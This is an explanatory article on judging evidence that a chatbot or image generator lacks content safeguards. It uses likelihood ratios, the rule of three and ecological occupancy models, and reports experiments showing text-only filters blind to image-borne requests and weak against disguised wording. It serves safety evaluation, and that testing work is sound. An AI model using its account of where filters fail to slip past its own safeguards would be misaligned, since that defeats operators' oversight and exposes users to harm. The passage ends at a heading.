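# Evidence that an AI system lacks content safeguards

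## What content safeguards are and where they act

A content safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop, change or report prohibited content in an AI system such as a chatbot or an image generator. Commercial systems often use several kinds. In a model refusal, the model declines to answer because of its training or instructions. A filter, which many companies call a guardrail, is a separate classifier or rule that checks the request or the answer and can block it. A routing rule sends the request to a different model. Account monitoring checks a user's activity over time for misuse and can lead to a ban days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. It lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers.

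Some of that evidence comes from outsiders. A journalist or researcher types a request that the system's rules forbid, the system answers, and the tester concludes that it has no safeguards. Judging that conclusion requires knowing where the safeguards act and which of them the tester could have observed.

### The model and the product

A model is the trained network that turns a request into an answer. A product is everything a company puts around the model, such as the app, accounts, hidden instructions and filters. The two main ways to reach a model are to open an app such as ChatGPT or to write a program that sends requests through an application programming interface (API). Companies use APIs to build their own products on another company's model.

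An AI system can give different results through its API and its chat app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways, covering seven systems and nine benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They also divided the path from input to displayed answer into nine layers. The app includes hidden provider instructions that a default API request does not, and it may filter the answer after the model has produced it. Outsiders cannot check which exact version of the model is running. When the researchers added publicly circulated approximations of the hidden instructions to their API requests, the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Their benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery but did not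 count refusals, so the study shows that the route affects results but not that any safeguard causes the difference.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user voiced delusions or conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API endpoint that OpenAI provides for evaluating the chat model. Anyone testing only the endpoint would have concluded that this safeguard was almost absent. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so no fixed correction can be applied to API results. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also reports systematic differences in moderation between the API and web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT.

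Some researchers approximate a product by combining its components. OpenAI offers no API that returns what a ChatGPT web user would see, so *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) combines OpenAI's separate moderation service with a GPT model and counts a text as flagged if either one flags it. The accuracy of this approximation depends on whether ChatGPT combines the two in the same way, which the study has to assume.

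### One request, step by step

Suppose a user sends a request that the operator's rules forbid.

Safeguards can first act on the user's account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates access safeguards, which keep bad actors out of a system, from system safeguards, which stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of it. A third kind, maintenance safeguards, keeps the other two effective over time. A user blocked by an access safeguard sees a failed login or a missing feature, while a user it wrongly lets through sees an ordinary chat window. Account checks can also change later steps without any visible sign. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Two people can therefore type the same sentence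 and get different results even when everything is working as designed.

The operator usually puts a system prompt before the user's message. This is a block of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that may tell the model what to decline. A model that follows such an instruction politely refuses or changes the subject in its own words. If it answers instead, the user cannot tell whether it was given any such instruction.

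An input filter then reads the request. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the developer of the Claude models describes its classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect prohibited tasks or harmful outputs. They check more than the typed message: Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds memory, files and web search results to the list, so text that the user never wrote can set one off. What a block looks like varies by company:

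- Through the Gemini API, according to Google's *Safety settings*, the request fails with an error and a code such as "safety".
- Through Anthropic's API, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response arrives as a technical success whose stop reason is "refusal", usually with a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio".
- On its Azure service, Microsoft returns either an error or a normal response that gives "content_filter" as the reason it ended.

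If the filter misses a request, the request goes on to the model. The same happens if the filter is off, and then there may also be no record. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* specifies that a filter set to "off" blocks nothing and returns no metadata.

The model may still refuse, though training doesn't make it refuse every time. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity requests designed to get past trained refusals, Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell which layer produced it. Anthropic notes that model refusals and classifier blocks both return the stop reason "refusal", and that the category field identifies the classifier. Test software can also label refusals differently. The AI Security Institute's evaluation tool logs a final classifier refusal from Claude as "content_filter", so a researcher who searches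 those logs for "refusal" could miss it.

An output filter checks the model's answer. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells filters, describe this stage in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* as y′ = G(y), where y is the model's answer, G is the filter and y′ is what the user receives. The filter's residual risk is the probability that it accepts an answer, given that the answer is harmful. The researchers consider a residual risk of zero infeasible because language is too ambiguous. A working output filter replaces the answer with a standard message, cuts it off partway, or replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME}, whereas the user sees the whole answer if the filter fails.

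Routing makes a safeguard harder to detect because the user gets an answer even when the safeguard has worked. If a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's apps show a notice of the switch and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic made Fable's safeguards visible in June 2026, after an apology. Developers using the API receive the refusal unless they turn this fallback on. Once a conversation has switched, later turns can go straight to the fallback model without a marker in the reply, and only the model name and the usage record show which model answered. A tester who saved only the text would record those turns as answered requests.

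Review and account action come last. Microsoft says it emails Azure customers once it has confirmed abuse, and suspends access if the abuse continues or is severe. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated detection, followed by assessment by trained staff and possibly loss of access. Users don't see this process during the chat, whether or not it works.

The measured channel is the route and time window that the tester records, such as text replies in one app during one session. A visible intervention is a safeguard action that appears in that record. Account review almost never produces a visible intervention in a short test, and a silent change of model produces one only if the tester saves more than the text.

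### Six explanations for an answered request

In a hypothetical case, an education company sells a homework chatbot built on a rented model, and its terms of use ban "harassment". A tester posing as a pupil in the phone app asks for a rhyme mocking a classmate's weight. The chatbot writes four mocking lines. No warning appears, the session continues, and the tester saves the transcript. Any of the following could explain this result.

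1. No safeguard exists. The rented model has no training against such requests, and the company added no instruction or filter of its own. Outsiders often state this explanation too broadly. Google's API, for example, always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children, whatever the developer chooses. For a product built on it, "no safeguard against harassment" might be true while "no safeguards" is false.

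2. A safeguard exists but is off or misconfigured. The supplier offers a harassment filter and the company never switched it on. Google's adjustable filters, harassment among them, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, on the reasoning that the model is safe enough by itself for most uses. A filter can also drop out for a moment. MuleSoft, whose software connects companies to Amazon's filter, provides a "fail open" option that lets traffic through unmoderated if the filter does not respond in time, although its default is to reject the request.

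3. A safeguard runs but does not cover this input or product. Coverage means the inputs, languages, media and products that a safeguard actually reads. Here the company attached its filter to the website and forgot the phone app. Coverage can differ between neighbouring models as well: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passes some virology and toxicology requests to another model, and Opus 5 does not. A test of Opus 5 would say little about "Claude" in general.

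4. A safeguard covers the input but missed it. The filter read the rhyme and scored it just below the threshold for blocking. Google's adjustable filters in the Gemini API act on the probability that content is unsafe, not on how bad the harm would be. In Google's own illustration, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", which many readers would call worse. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on hate speech and found that the verdict depended fundamentally on the system.

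5. A safeguard detected the request and acted outside the measured channel, or only recorded it. Perhaps the chatbot alerted a teacher, who will read the message tomorrow. Or the company is trying out its filter in detect-only mode, a setting in which a filter records what it finds but blocks nothing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud division, shows what such a record looks like: the violence entry reads "detected: true" and the action reads "NONE". Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describe a similar mode. In both, the finding goes to the developer's program, and the chat window need not show it.

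6. The policy permits the answer, or the answer was not really harmful. The company's working definition of harassment might cover threats and slurs and leave out a single unkind rhyme. Google invites this kind of adjustment, with the example of a video game whose dialogue may need more "dangerous" content than other products. A second reader might also find the four lines too mild to count.

In explanations 1 to 4, the safeguard is absent, is inactive, does not cover the case, or is ineffective. In everyday speech, people describe all four by saying the system "has no guardrails". In explanations 5 and 6, the safeguard may be doing exactly what its operator wants.

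Some failures are hard to classify. A filter built for English may give a Zulu message a meaninglessly low score. That failure belongs under explanation 4, because the filter did process the message. If the operator sends the filter only English text, the failure belongs under explanation 3. The two look alike from outside. In *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues found evasive replies in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones, but rates like these are not enough to distinguish a gap in coverage from a difference in accuracy. Detect-only mode can also fall under either of two explanations. It belongs under explanation 5 if the operator chose it, and under explanation 2 (misconfiguration) if someone forgot to turn blocking on after a trial, even though the log holds a correct detection.

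More than one explanation can hold at once, because each applies to a single safeguard and a system has several. The rhyme could reach the tester only if no safeguard blocked it. For example, the model's training may have missed it (4) while the input filter was off (2) and an output filter had never existed (1).

### Repairs and accusations

The transcript is the same in all six cases, but the cases differ in what the company should do about it and what a critic may fairly say.

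| Explanation | Repair | Accusation it would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. None exists | Build or buy one | The company released the product without protection against this harm |
| 2. Off or misconfigured | Correct the setting and check it after each update | The company had protection and failed to run it |
| 3. Does not cover this | Extend it to the missing app, language or medium | The company protected some users and left out others |
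| 4. Missed it | Improve the classifier or lower its threshold | The protection is weaker than users would expect |
| 5. Acted elsewhere or only recorded | Start blocking, or review sooner; possibly nothing | The company detected the request and let the answer through |
| 6. Permitted or harmless | Rewrite the policy; possibly nothing | The rules are too lax, or there is no case to answer |

A wrong diagnosis wastes effort. Buying a second filter does nothing for a company whose first one is turned off. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful requests but tends to block more harmless ones, a trade-off that Kumar and colleagues set out to measure. Under explanation 3, the company would block more harmless requests on the website and gain nothing in the phone app.

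The accusations differ in seriousness as well as in kind. Explanation 5 can be the most awkward for the company, though it sounds the mildest because a safeguard worked. A log entry shows that the company's system had identified the request, whereas under explanation 1 nobody may have thought about harassment at all. But if the alert reached a teacher the next morning, a report of "no safeguards" would be wrong.

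Different parties are also responsible for different safeguards. The education company chose the settings and decided which apps to protect, so its transcript doesn't prove that the developer of the underlying model has no safeguards. Similarly, a researcher who calls a model through its API with the optional filters at their default of "off" has tested only one configuration, meaning the settings, model version, account type and region in force at the time. That test doesn't prove that the developer's own consumer app lacks safeguards, because the app may run under a different configuration.

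## How failing to see a safeguard bears on whether one exists

A blocked request is stronger evidence than an answered one. If the homework chatbot declines to write the mocking rhyme and shows a notice from its safety filter, it has at least one safeguard, however many other requests it answers. An answered request is evidence that safeguards are absent only to the degree that a working safeguard would have blocked it where the tester could see.

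Biologists face the same asymmetry when deciding whether a species has died out. According to *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach*, one certain sighting proves that a species survives, but an extinct species is extremely difficult to distinguish from one that nobody has observed lately. In 2007 a researcher mistakenly declared the Aldabra banded snail extinct because nobody had sighted a live specimen or a recent shell after 1997.

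A block shows that a safeguard exists only if a safeguard caused it. A request can also fail because the server is overloaded or the connection drops, and a model may give an evasive reply because it misunderstood the question. Ecologists can make the equivalent mistake. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) warns that false detections lead them to overestimate how many places a species occupies. Suppose that 2% of all requests to the chatbot, including harmless ones, end in an unexplained error. A tester who sends 100 forbidden requests should then expect about two errors even if the company has no safeguards. Testers can measure this error rate by sending matched harmless requests as negative controls. The cause of a block is much easier to identify when the response gives a reason, such as the "safety" code that Google returns through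 the Gemini API.

A block on a request about weapons would still leave open whether the chatbot has any safeguard against harassment.

### What an answered request is worth

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) criticised calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Many of these trials were too small to reliably detect a real difference. In a sample of 71 that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1978 and 1979, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

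One example is a trial that compared two treatments for variceal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But if the difference they considered worthwhile was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result, about the same chance as it would have, under the usual convention, if there were no difference at all. A non-significant result was therefore about equally likely either way, and doctors could learn almost nothing from it.

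The law of likelihood, a principle from the philosophy of science, also applies to evidence about safeguards. Under this principle, an observation favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable under A than under B. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours A.

How much an unblocked request shows depends on the detection probability, *d*, which is the chance that a working safeguard would visibly intervene in one trial. If no safeguard exists, the request always goes unblocked, barring stray errors. If a safeguard exists, the request goes unblocked with probability 1 − *d*. One unblocked request therefore favours absence by a ratio of 1/(1 − *d*). This ratio is 20 when *d* is 0.95, 2 when *d* is 0.5, and about 1.05 when *d* is 0.05. When *d* is zero, the ratio is 1 and the tester has learned nothing about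 whether a safeguard exists.

Taken literally, Altman and Bland's title is too strong, because an unblocked request is evidence of absence whenever *d* is above zero. That evidence can still be too weak to act on.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to this way of thinking, which he calls the Probabilistic View. It holds that missing evidence counts when researchers had a high expectation of finding it. Scientists who study the Earth's distant past rarely have such an expectation, yet they argue from missing evidence anyway. Brewer thinks this is justified because the argument gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The likelihood ratio already answers part of his objection, since it gives some weight to missing evidence that researchers had little chance of finding. His point about investigating hypotheses also applies well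 to safeguard testing. An unblocked rhyme is a good reason to ask whether the company attached its filter to the phone app, but a much weaker reason to publish the claim that the company has no filter.

### From unblocked requests to a probability of absence

A likelihood ratio measures how far the evidence should move an opinion. To end up with a probability, the tester also needs a starting point, called the prior: the probability *a* that no safeguard exists, judged before the test. If *n* independent trials produce no visible intervention, Bayes' theorem gives

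P(absent | *n* trials without intervention) = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)^*n*)

The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways to get this result. Either there is no safeguard, which has probability *a*, or there is one and it went unseen *n* times in a row, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)^*n*. The formula gives the first probability as a share of the total.

Suppose the tester thinks it fairly unlikely that a company would sell a homework chatbot with no protection against harassment, and sets *a* at 0.2. Suppose a working safeguard would visibly block half of all requests for help with harassment, so *d* is 0.5. The tester sends five different requests and the chatbot answers them all. A working safeguard would miss all five with probability 0.5^5, or 0.03125. The probability that the safeguard is absent therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03125), or about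 0.89.

That result depends on the assumption that a test would detect any safeguard half the time. But a test that records only the chat has no chance of detecting a system that alerts a teacher the next morning, or a filter in detect-only mode. If the claim is that no safeguard exists at all, the safeguards the test can't detect also include a filter that someone switched off or attached only to the website.

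Suppose the tester splits the 0.8 probability of "present" equally, giving 0.4 to safeguards with *d* = 0.5 and 0.4 to safeguards of this kind, with *d* = 0. After five unblocked requests, the probability of absence is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.03125), or 0.33. More requests hardly change this result, because they can rule out the visible safeguards but don't reduce the 0.4 for invisible ones. The probability of absence therefore never rises above 0.2 / 0.6, or one third.

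The table gives the probability of absence after different numbers of unblocked requests, always starting from 0.2.

| Unblocked requests | Every safeguard has *d* = 0.5 | Every safeguard has *d* = 0.1 | Half have *d* = 0.5, half have *d* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Sending more requests can make up for a low detection probability, but not for a probability of zero, where the test cannot detect the safeguard at all. When *d* is 0.1, five requests achieve little, but fifty bring the figure to 0.98.

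For the same reason, putting an average detection probability into the formula gives the wrong answer. The average in the last column is 0.25. A tester who used that figure for every safeguard would calculate a probability of absence of 0.99 after 20 requests, when the correct answer is one third.

The tester's confidence that safeguards are absent can't exceed *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*), where *a* is the prior probability that they are absent and *h* is the probability that, if safeguards exist, the test can't detect them. With a prior of 0.2, the tester can reach 95% confidence only if *h* is below about 1.3%. Few outsiders could justify a figure that low for a commercial product. They can do more by recording more information about each reply, such as the name of the model that produced it.

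### The rule of three

Many testers would rather not choose a prior, and report a confidence limit instead. When a test produces no interventions, they usually use the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is approximately 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) derive the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If the event has probability *r* in each trial, the chance of not seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, this limit is approximately 3/*n* when *n* is large. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this shortcut for more than 30 trials.

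A paper written for surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their own operations examined published series of keyhole operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

If a tester sees no interventions in 10 independent trials, the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of 26% on the intervention rate. With 100 trials, the limit falls to 3%. So if a safeguard visibly blocked more than 3% of requests like these, a tester would see no blocks in 100 trials less than 5% of the time.

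These percentages describe how often the product visibly intervenes, not the probability that a safeguard exists. A result of 0 in 100 therefore does not make it 95% or 97% certain that the company has no safeguard. A visible rate below 3% is consistent with no safeguard, but also with a filter that catches one request in 50. A team that reviewed every conversation overnight would also leave the visible rate at zero. The 3% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, so testing a hundred English text messages sets no limit on how often the product blocks images.

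The upper limit is also a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder indicated by her result affects about one baby in 250,000. The chance that Casey had it depended on the test's false-positive rate, but the test had produced no false positives so far.

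If the true false positive rate was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. If her parents had used the upper limit from the rule of three, they would have put the chance at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues combined the screening record with what experts knew about the test and estimated about 5%. The upper limit looked cautious, but it made a serious illness seem less likely than it was.

To judge whether a safeguard caused a single unexplained error after a long run of normal replies, a tester needs a realistic estimate of how often harmless requests fail. A tester who instead assumes the highest failure rate consistent with the data will overestimate the chance that a real block was an accident.

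### Near-duplicate prompts

Both the rule of three and the probability formula assume independent trials. Testers often break this assumption by writing a few requests and rewording each one several times. If a filter misses "write a rhyme mocking my classmate's weight", it will probably miss the same request with "poem" in place of "rhyme".

In the extreme case, the tester sends the same request five times to a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text. The five attempts count as one trial, so in the earlier example the probability that the safeguard is absent would be 0.33, as in the first row of the table, not 0.89.

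Most sets of prompts fall somewhere in between. A standard correction from survey sampling divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of near-duplicates and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. This correlation is zero if the prompts in a family behave independently and one if they always get the same result. For ten families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 100 prompts are worth about 18 independent trials. The upper limit on the visible intervention rate rises from 3% to about 15%.

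Adding more rewordings barely helps, because at this correlation ten families can never be worth more than 20 independent trials, even with a thousand prompts in each. Writing more families helps much more, since 100 prompts written as 50 pairs are worth about 67 independent trials, which lowers the limit to about 4%.

The correction is rough because statisticians designed it for the precision of averages, not for runs of zeros. It also requires a value for the correlation, which the tester cannot estimate from a test without any interventions because every result is the same. The tester has to take the value from another system where some requests were blocked, or show how the limit changes across several plausible values. Readers cannot do either if a report gives only the total number of prompts.

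### How ecologists infer absence

Ecologists face this kind of problem when they visit a pond and hear no toads, and they have a well-developed method for it. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, start from the principle that failing to detect a species does not imply absence unless detection is certain. Their model uses repeated visits to many sites to estimate two unknowns, the probability ψ that the species occupies a site and the probability *p* that a visitor detects it on one visit to an occupied site.

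If a visitor hears nothing on five visits, either the species was there and the visitor missed it each time, or it was not there. If *p* is the same on each visit, the probability of hearing nothing on all five is ψ(1 − *p*)^5 + (1 − ψ). This is the denominator of the formula for safeguards, with ψ in place of 1 − *a* and *p* in place of *d*.

The repeated visits make it possible to estimate *p*. If a volunteer hears toads at a pond on two visits out of five, the toads were presumably there all along, so the other three visits were misses. The model uses records like this to estimate how often visitors fail to hear toads that are present, then applies that estimate to the ponds where nobody heard any.

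MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on records from volunteers in Maryland, who listened after sundown for three minutes. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetlands, or 34%. The model estimated that toads occupied 49%, with a wide margin of error. By that estimate, toads lived at about four of the 19 wetlands where nobody had heard them. For another species, the spring peeper, the correction was only from 83% to 85%.

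The method has limits even when used to survey toads. In simulations, it gave reasonable estimates when the detection probability *p* was at least 0.3 and there were at least five visits. When *p* was lower, it sometimes estimated that the species occupied nearly every site.

Kéry (2002), in *Inferring the absence of a species*, asked how many times an ecologist must visit a site without finding an asp viper, smooth snake or grass snake before assuming that the species is absent. The calculation requires a known probability of detecting the snake on each visit, which can vary with habitat, season, population size and observer. *Was it there?* (2005) states that surveys of this type can never confirm that a species is absent. Testers of AI systems seldom apply this standard. A claim that a chatbot has no safeguards should come with an estimate of how often the test would have revealed a safeguard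 if it existed, and that estimate should fit the language, product and account type tested.

The comparison with ecology fails in several ways, most of which make the tester's job harder. The 2002 model assumes that no site gains or loses the species during the survey, but an operator can switch on a filter overnight, perhaps because a journalist asked about it. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction*, extended the model to populations that come and go, and applied it to spotted owls and tiger salamanders. Unlike an owl population, though, a company may well change its product in response to a published test. A later test that finds a filter therefore does not prove that the earlier one missed it.

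An operator can also make a hidden safeguard visible, as Anthropic reportedly did with its Fable model. This makes the safeguard easier to detect without adding a new one, so a test run before the change could miss a safeguard that a test run afterward finds.

Ecologists can also use what they learn about toads at one pond to predict how toads behave at another, because the toads belong to the same species. Two companies' filters may have nothing in common, so a detection probability measured on one product is a weak guide to another. It is better to test the product itself with a positive control, which is a request known to trigger the safeguard when it works. But the tester has to know of such a request in advance, and when the safeguard may not exist, often nobody outside the company knows of one.

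### Whether the prior is arbitrary

Ecologists who have surveyed 29 wetlands also know roughly what share has toads, and they can use that share as the starting probability for any one wetland. Someone testing a single chatbot has no such survey, so the prior of 0.2 in the worked example was an assumption. Critics of this approach object that a result based on an assumption is only an opinion expressed as a number.

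The choice of prior affects the result enough that a company's lawyer and a campaigner could each pick one that suited them. With five unblocked requests and a detection probability of 0.5 per request, a prior probability of 0.05 that the safeguard is absent rises to 0.63, and a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.97.

Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues examined several priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance about a rate. These usually give similar answers, but they disagree when the count is zero. After ten trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate can be as high as 24% or arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the prior. All of these priors also put half their weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd for something like a serious reaction to a drug.

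Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge and stating it openly. In their main example, none of 167 patients given a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer, had reacted badly. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of such reactions. But doctors knew that the old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and might reasonably have been 95% sure that the new one carried less than five times that risk. When this knowledge was included, the corresponding limit was 0.11%. For a chatbot, similar knowledge might come from the supplier's documentation or from the safeguards on comparable products. Giving reasons for a prior lets readers challenge it, which they cannot do with an unexplained default.

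The other reply is to leave the prior out and report only the likelihood ratio. Perneger (2023) suggests this for clinical trials, particularly those that find no significant difference. In the worked example, five unblocked requests are 32 times as probable with no safeguard as with a safeguard of *d* = 0.5. Readers can multiply their own prior odds by 32. Someone who started at odds of one to four (a probability of 0.2) ends at eight to one (0.89). The lawyer and the campaigner can then agree on how strong the test's evidence is, even though their priors differ.

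This reply works when the alternative to absence is a single, specific safeguard. It works less well against the general claim that "some safeguard exists", because that claim covers many possible safeguards with different detection probabilities. The tester has to average over these probabilities, and the weights are themselves priors. If half of the weight goes to safeguards the trials cannot detect, the ratio falls from 32 to 1.9, and further trials cannot raise it above 2.

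A tester can avoid the hidden weights by reporting a separate ratio for each alternative. For the homework chatbot, the five answered requests favour "no safeguard" by 32 to 1 over a filter that visibly blocks half of such requests, but by only about 1.7 to 1 over a filter that visibly blocks one in ten. The ratio is 1 to 1 for an alert that goes to a teacher the next day, because the transcript would have looked the same with or without it.

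## Experiments in which the safeguards are known

Researchers who install a filter themselves can measure the detection probability, which someone testing a commercial chatbot has to guess. They know that the filter exists, what it reads and what message the system shows when it blocks a request, so they can check whether an outsider looking at the same responses would reach the right conclusion.

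In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed filters in front of models that accept both text and images, then counted how many of each system's refusals came from the filter and how many from the model. Published tests usually report only the total, which readers tend to credit entirely to the filter.

### Separating blocks from model refusals

The main comparison used WildGuard, a publicly available filter that reads only text, with two models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Anyone can download and run these models, so the researchers could rule out a hidden filter added by the supplier. In each condition they sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

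The filter checks each request first. If it classifies the request as unsafe, the system returns a fixed refusal message without passing the request to the model. Otherwise, the model receives the request unchanged and may still refuse it. A request can therefore be counted as a block or a model refusal, but not both.

Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a block only if it matched the fixed message exactly. A looser rule, such as counting anything that resembled the message, would have included refusals that the model wrote itself. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which of the other responses were refusals. The filter's share of the refusals is

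share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals)

With 28 blocks and 34 model refusals, for example, blocks make up 28/62, or 45%, of the total. The calculation uses only saved responses, so researchers can apply it to past experiments.

Counting model refusals requires judgement, unlike counting blocks, but the refusal count changed by no more than one point when GPT-5-mini judged the same responses again. In 259 of 5,000 responses, the model declined and then partly complied, so one judge recorded a refusal and another recorded harmful content.

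### One filter, three results

WildGuard's share of the refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what it had to read.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals | WildGuard's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing of the request, which arrived as an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The request as the user sent it, in disguised wording | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
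| The plain request behind the disguised one | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last row can easily occur in a test but not in a real product, where a user who disguises a request does not also supply the plain version. The software that Zhang and colleagues started from had a single field for the request, so it could not record that the user's wording differed from the plain version. They found similar weaknesses in other published test software, but the only inflated result they could identify was their own. In that result, a safeguard that rechecks the model's answer and rewrites it if necessary appeared to cut harmful answers by 63 percentage points. The reduction fell to 3 points when the safeguard received only what a user would have sent.

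The last two settings differ only in what the filter reads, because the model received identical input in both. The paper describes all three settings this way, but in the first, the model had to read undisguised requests from an image, so its task also changed. A fairer comparison for the image row is the same plain requests sent as text, and WildGuard blocked all 100 of those.

Zhang and colleagues thought of this analysis after collecting their first data, which raised the risk of finding a pattern by chance. They therefore registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new conditions, and the predictions held. Repeating the full text experiment gave almost the same counts. The pattern seems reliable for this filter and these two models, but the percentages may not apply to other filters or models.

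These counts also show how strongly an unblocked request would suggest that WildGuard is absent, to an outsider who could recognise its message. For plain text, the rule of three puts the filter's miss rate below about 3%, so one unblocked request would favour absence by at least 33 to 1. For disguised text, where the detection probability was about 0.3, the ratio would be only 1.4 to 1. For images it would be exactly 1 to 1, however many the tester sent. A tester therefore needs a separate detection probability for each kind of request.

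### Filters that never receive the input

A filter that blocks none of 100 harmful images could be reading them badly or not receiving them at all. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues added 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless requests that filters often mistake for harmful. They sent these in both forms to two text-only filters, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, and to GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images as well as text.

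| Filter and form of the request | Harmful, blocked | Harmless but misleading, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard, text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

Blocking no harmless requests is a warning sign here, though it would normally be a good result, because WildGuard had blocked 78 of the misleading requests when they came as text. Each of the two text-only filters gave the same verdict on all 300 images, from plainly harmful to plainly innocent, so their output carried no information about what the images contained. Zhang and colleagues call such a filter blind rather than inaccurate.

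Even this pattern does not prove that the images never reached the filter. A filter that received every image and labelled it safe would produce the same rows of zeros, and so would a filter that had been switched off for images. The researchers knew the images had not reached the two text-only filters because neither has an image input and their own software removed the image before calling the filter. They do not claim this about a commercial filter they cannot inspect, or about a system that extracts the text from an image before filtering it.

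A filter can also be uninformative because it blocks everything. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless requests on matching topics. PromptGuard flagged 100% of the harmful requests and practically all of the harmless ones, so its verdict did not help to tell them apart. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones, so a block by Llama Guard was good evidence that a request was harmful.

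### Refusals that the filter did not produce

With GuardReasoner-VL in front of InternVL3, the system refused all 100 harmful requests sent as images, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. With either text-only filter, the system refused 91, but the filter produced none of them. The totals alone would wrongly suggest that all three filters worked well.

Pixtral, which is much less inclined to refuse than InternVL3, gave harmful answers to 59 of the 100 images with WildGuard installed and to 60 with no filter. The figures for InternVL3 were 7 and 8. An outsider testing with images might report strong safeguards in the InternVL3 product and almost none in the Pixtral one, but the difference would come from the models' training, since WildGuard cannot see images in either product.

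A report that the Pixtral system had no filter would also be wrong, because WildGuard reduced Pixtral's harmful answers from 45 to 0 when the same requests came as text. A system that blocks nothing in one channel may therefore still have a filter. Similarly, a high refusal rate does not show that an installed filter works.

### Switching a filter on and off

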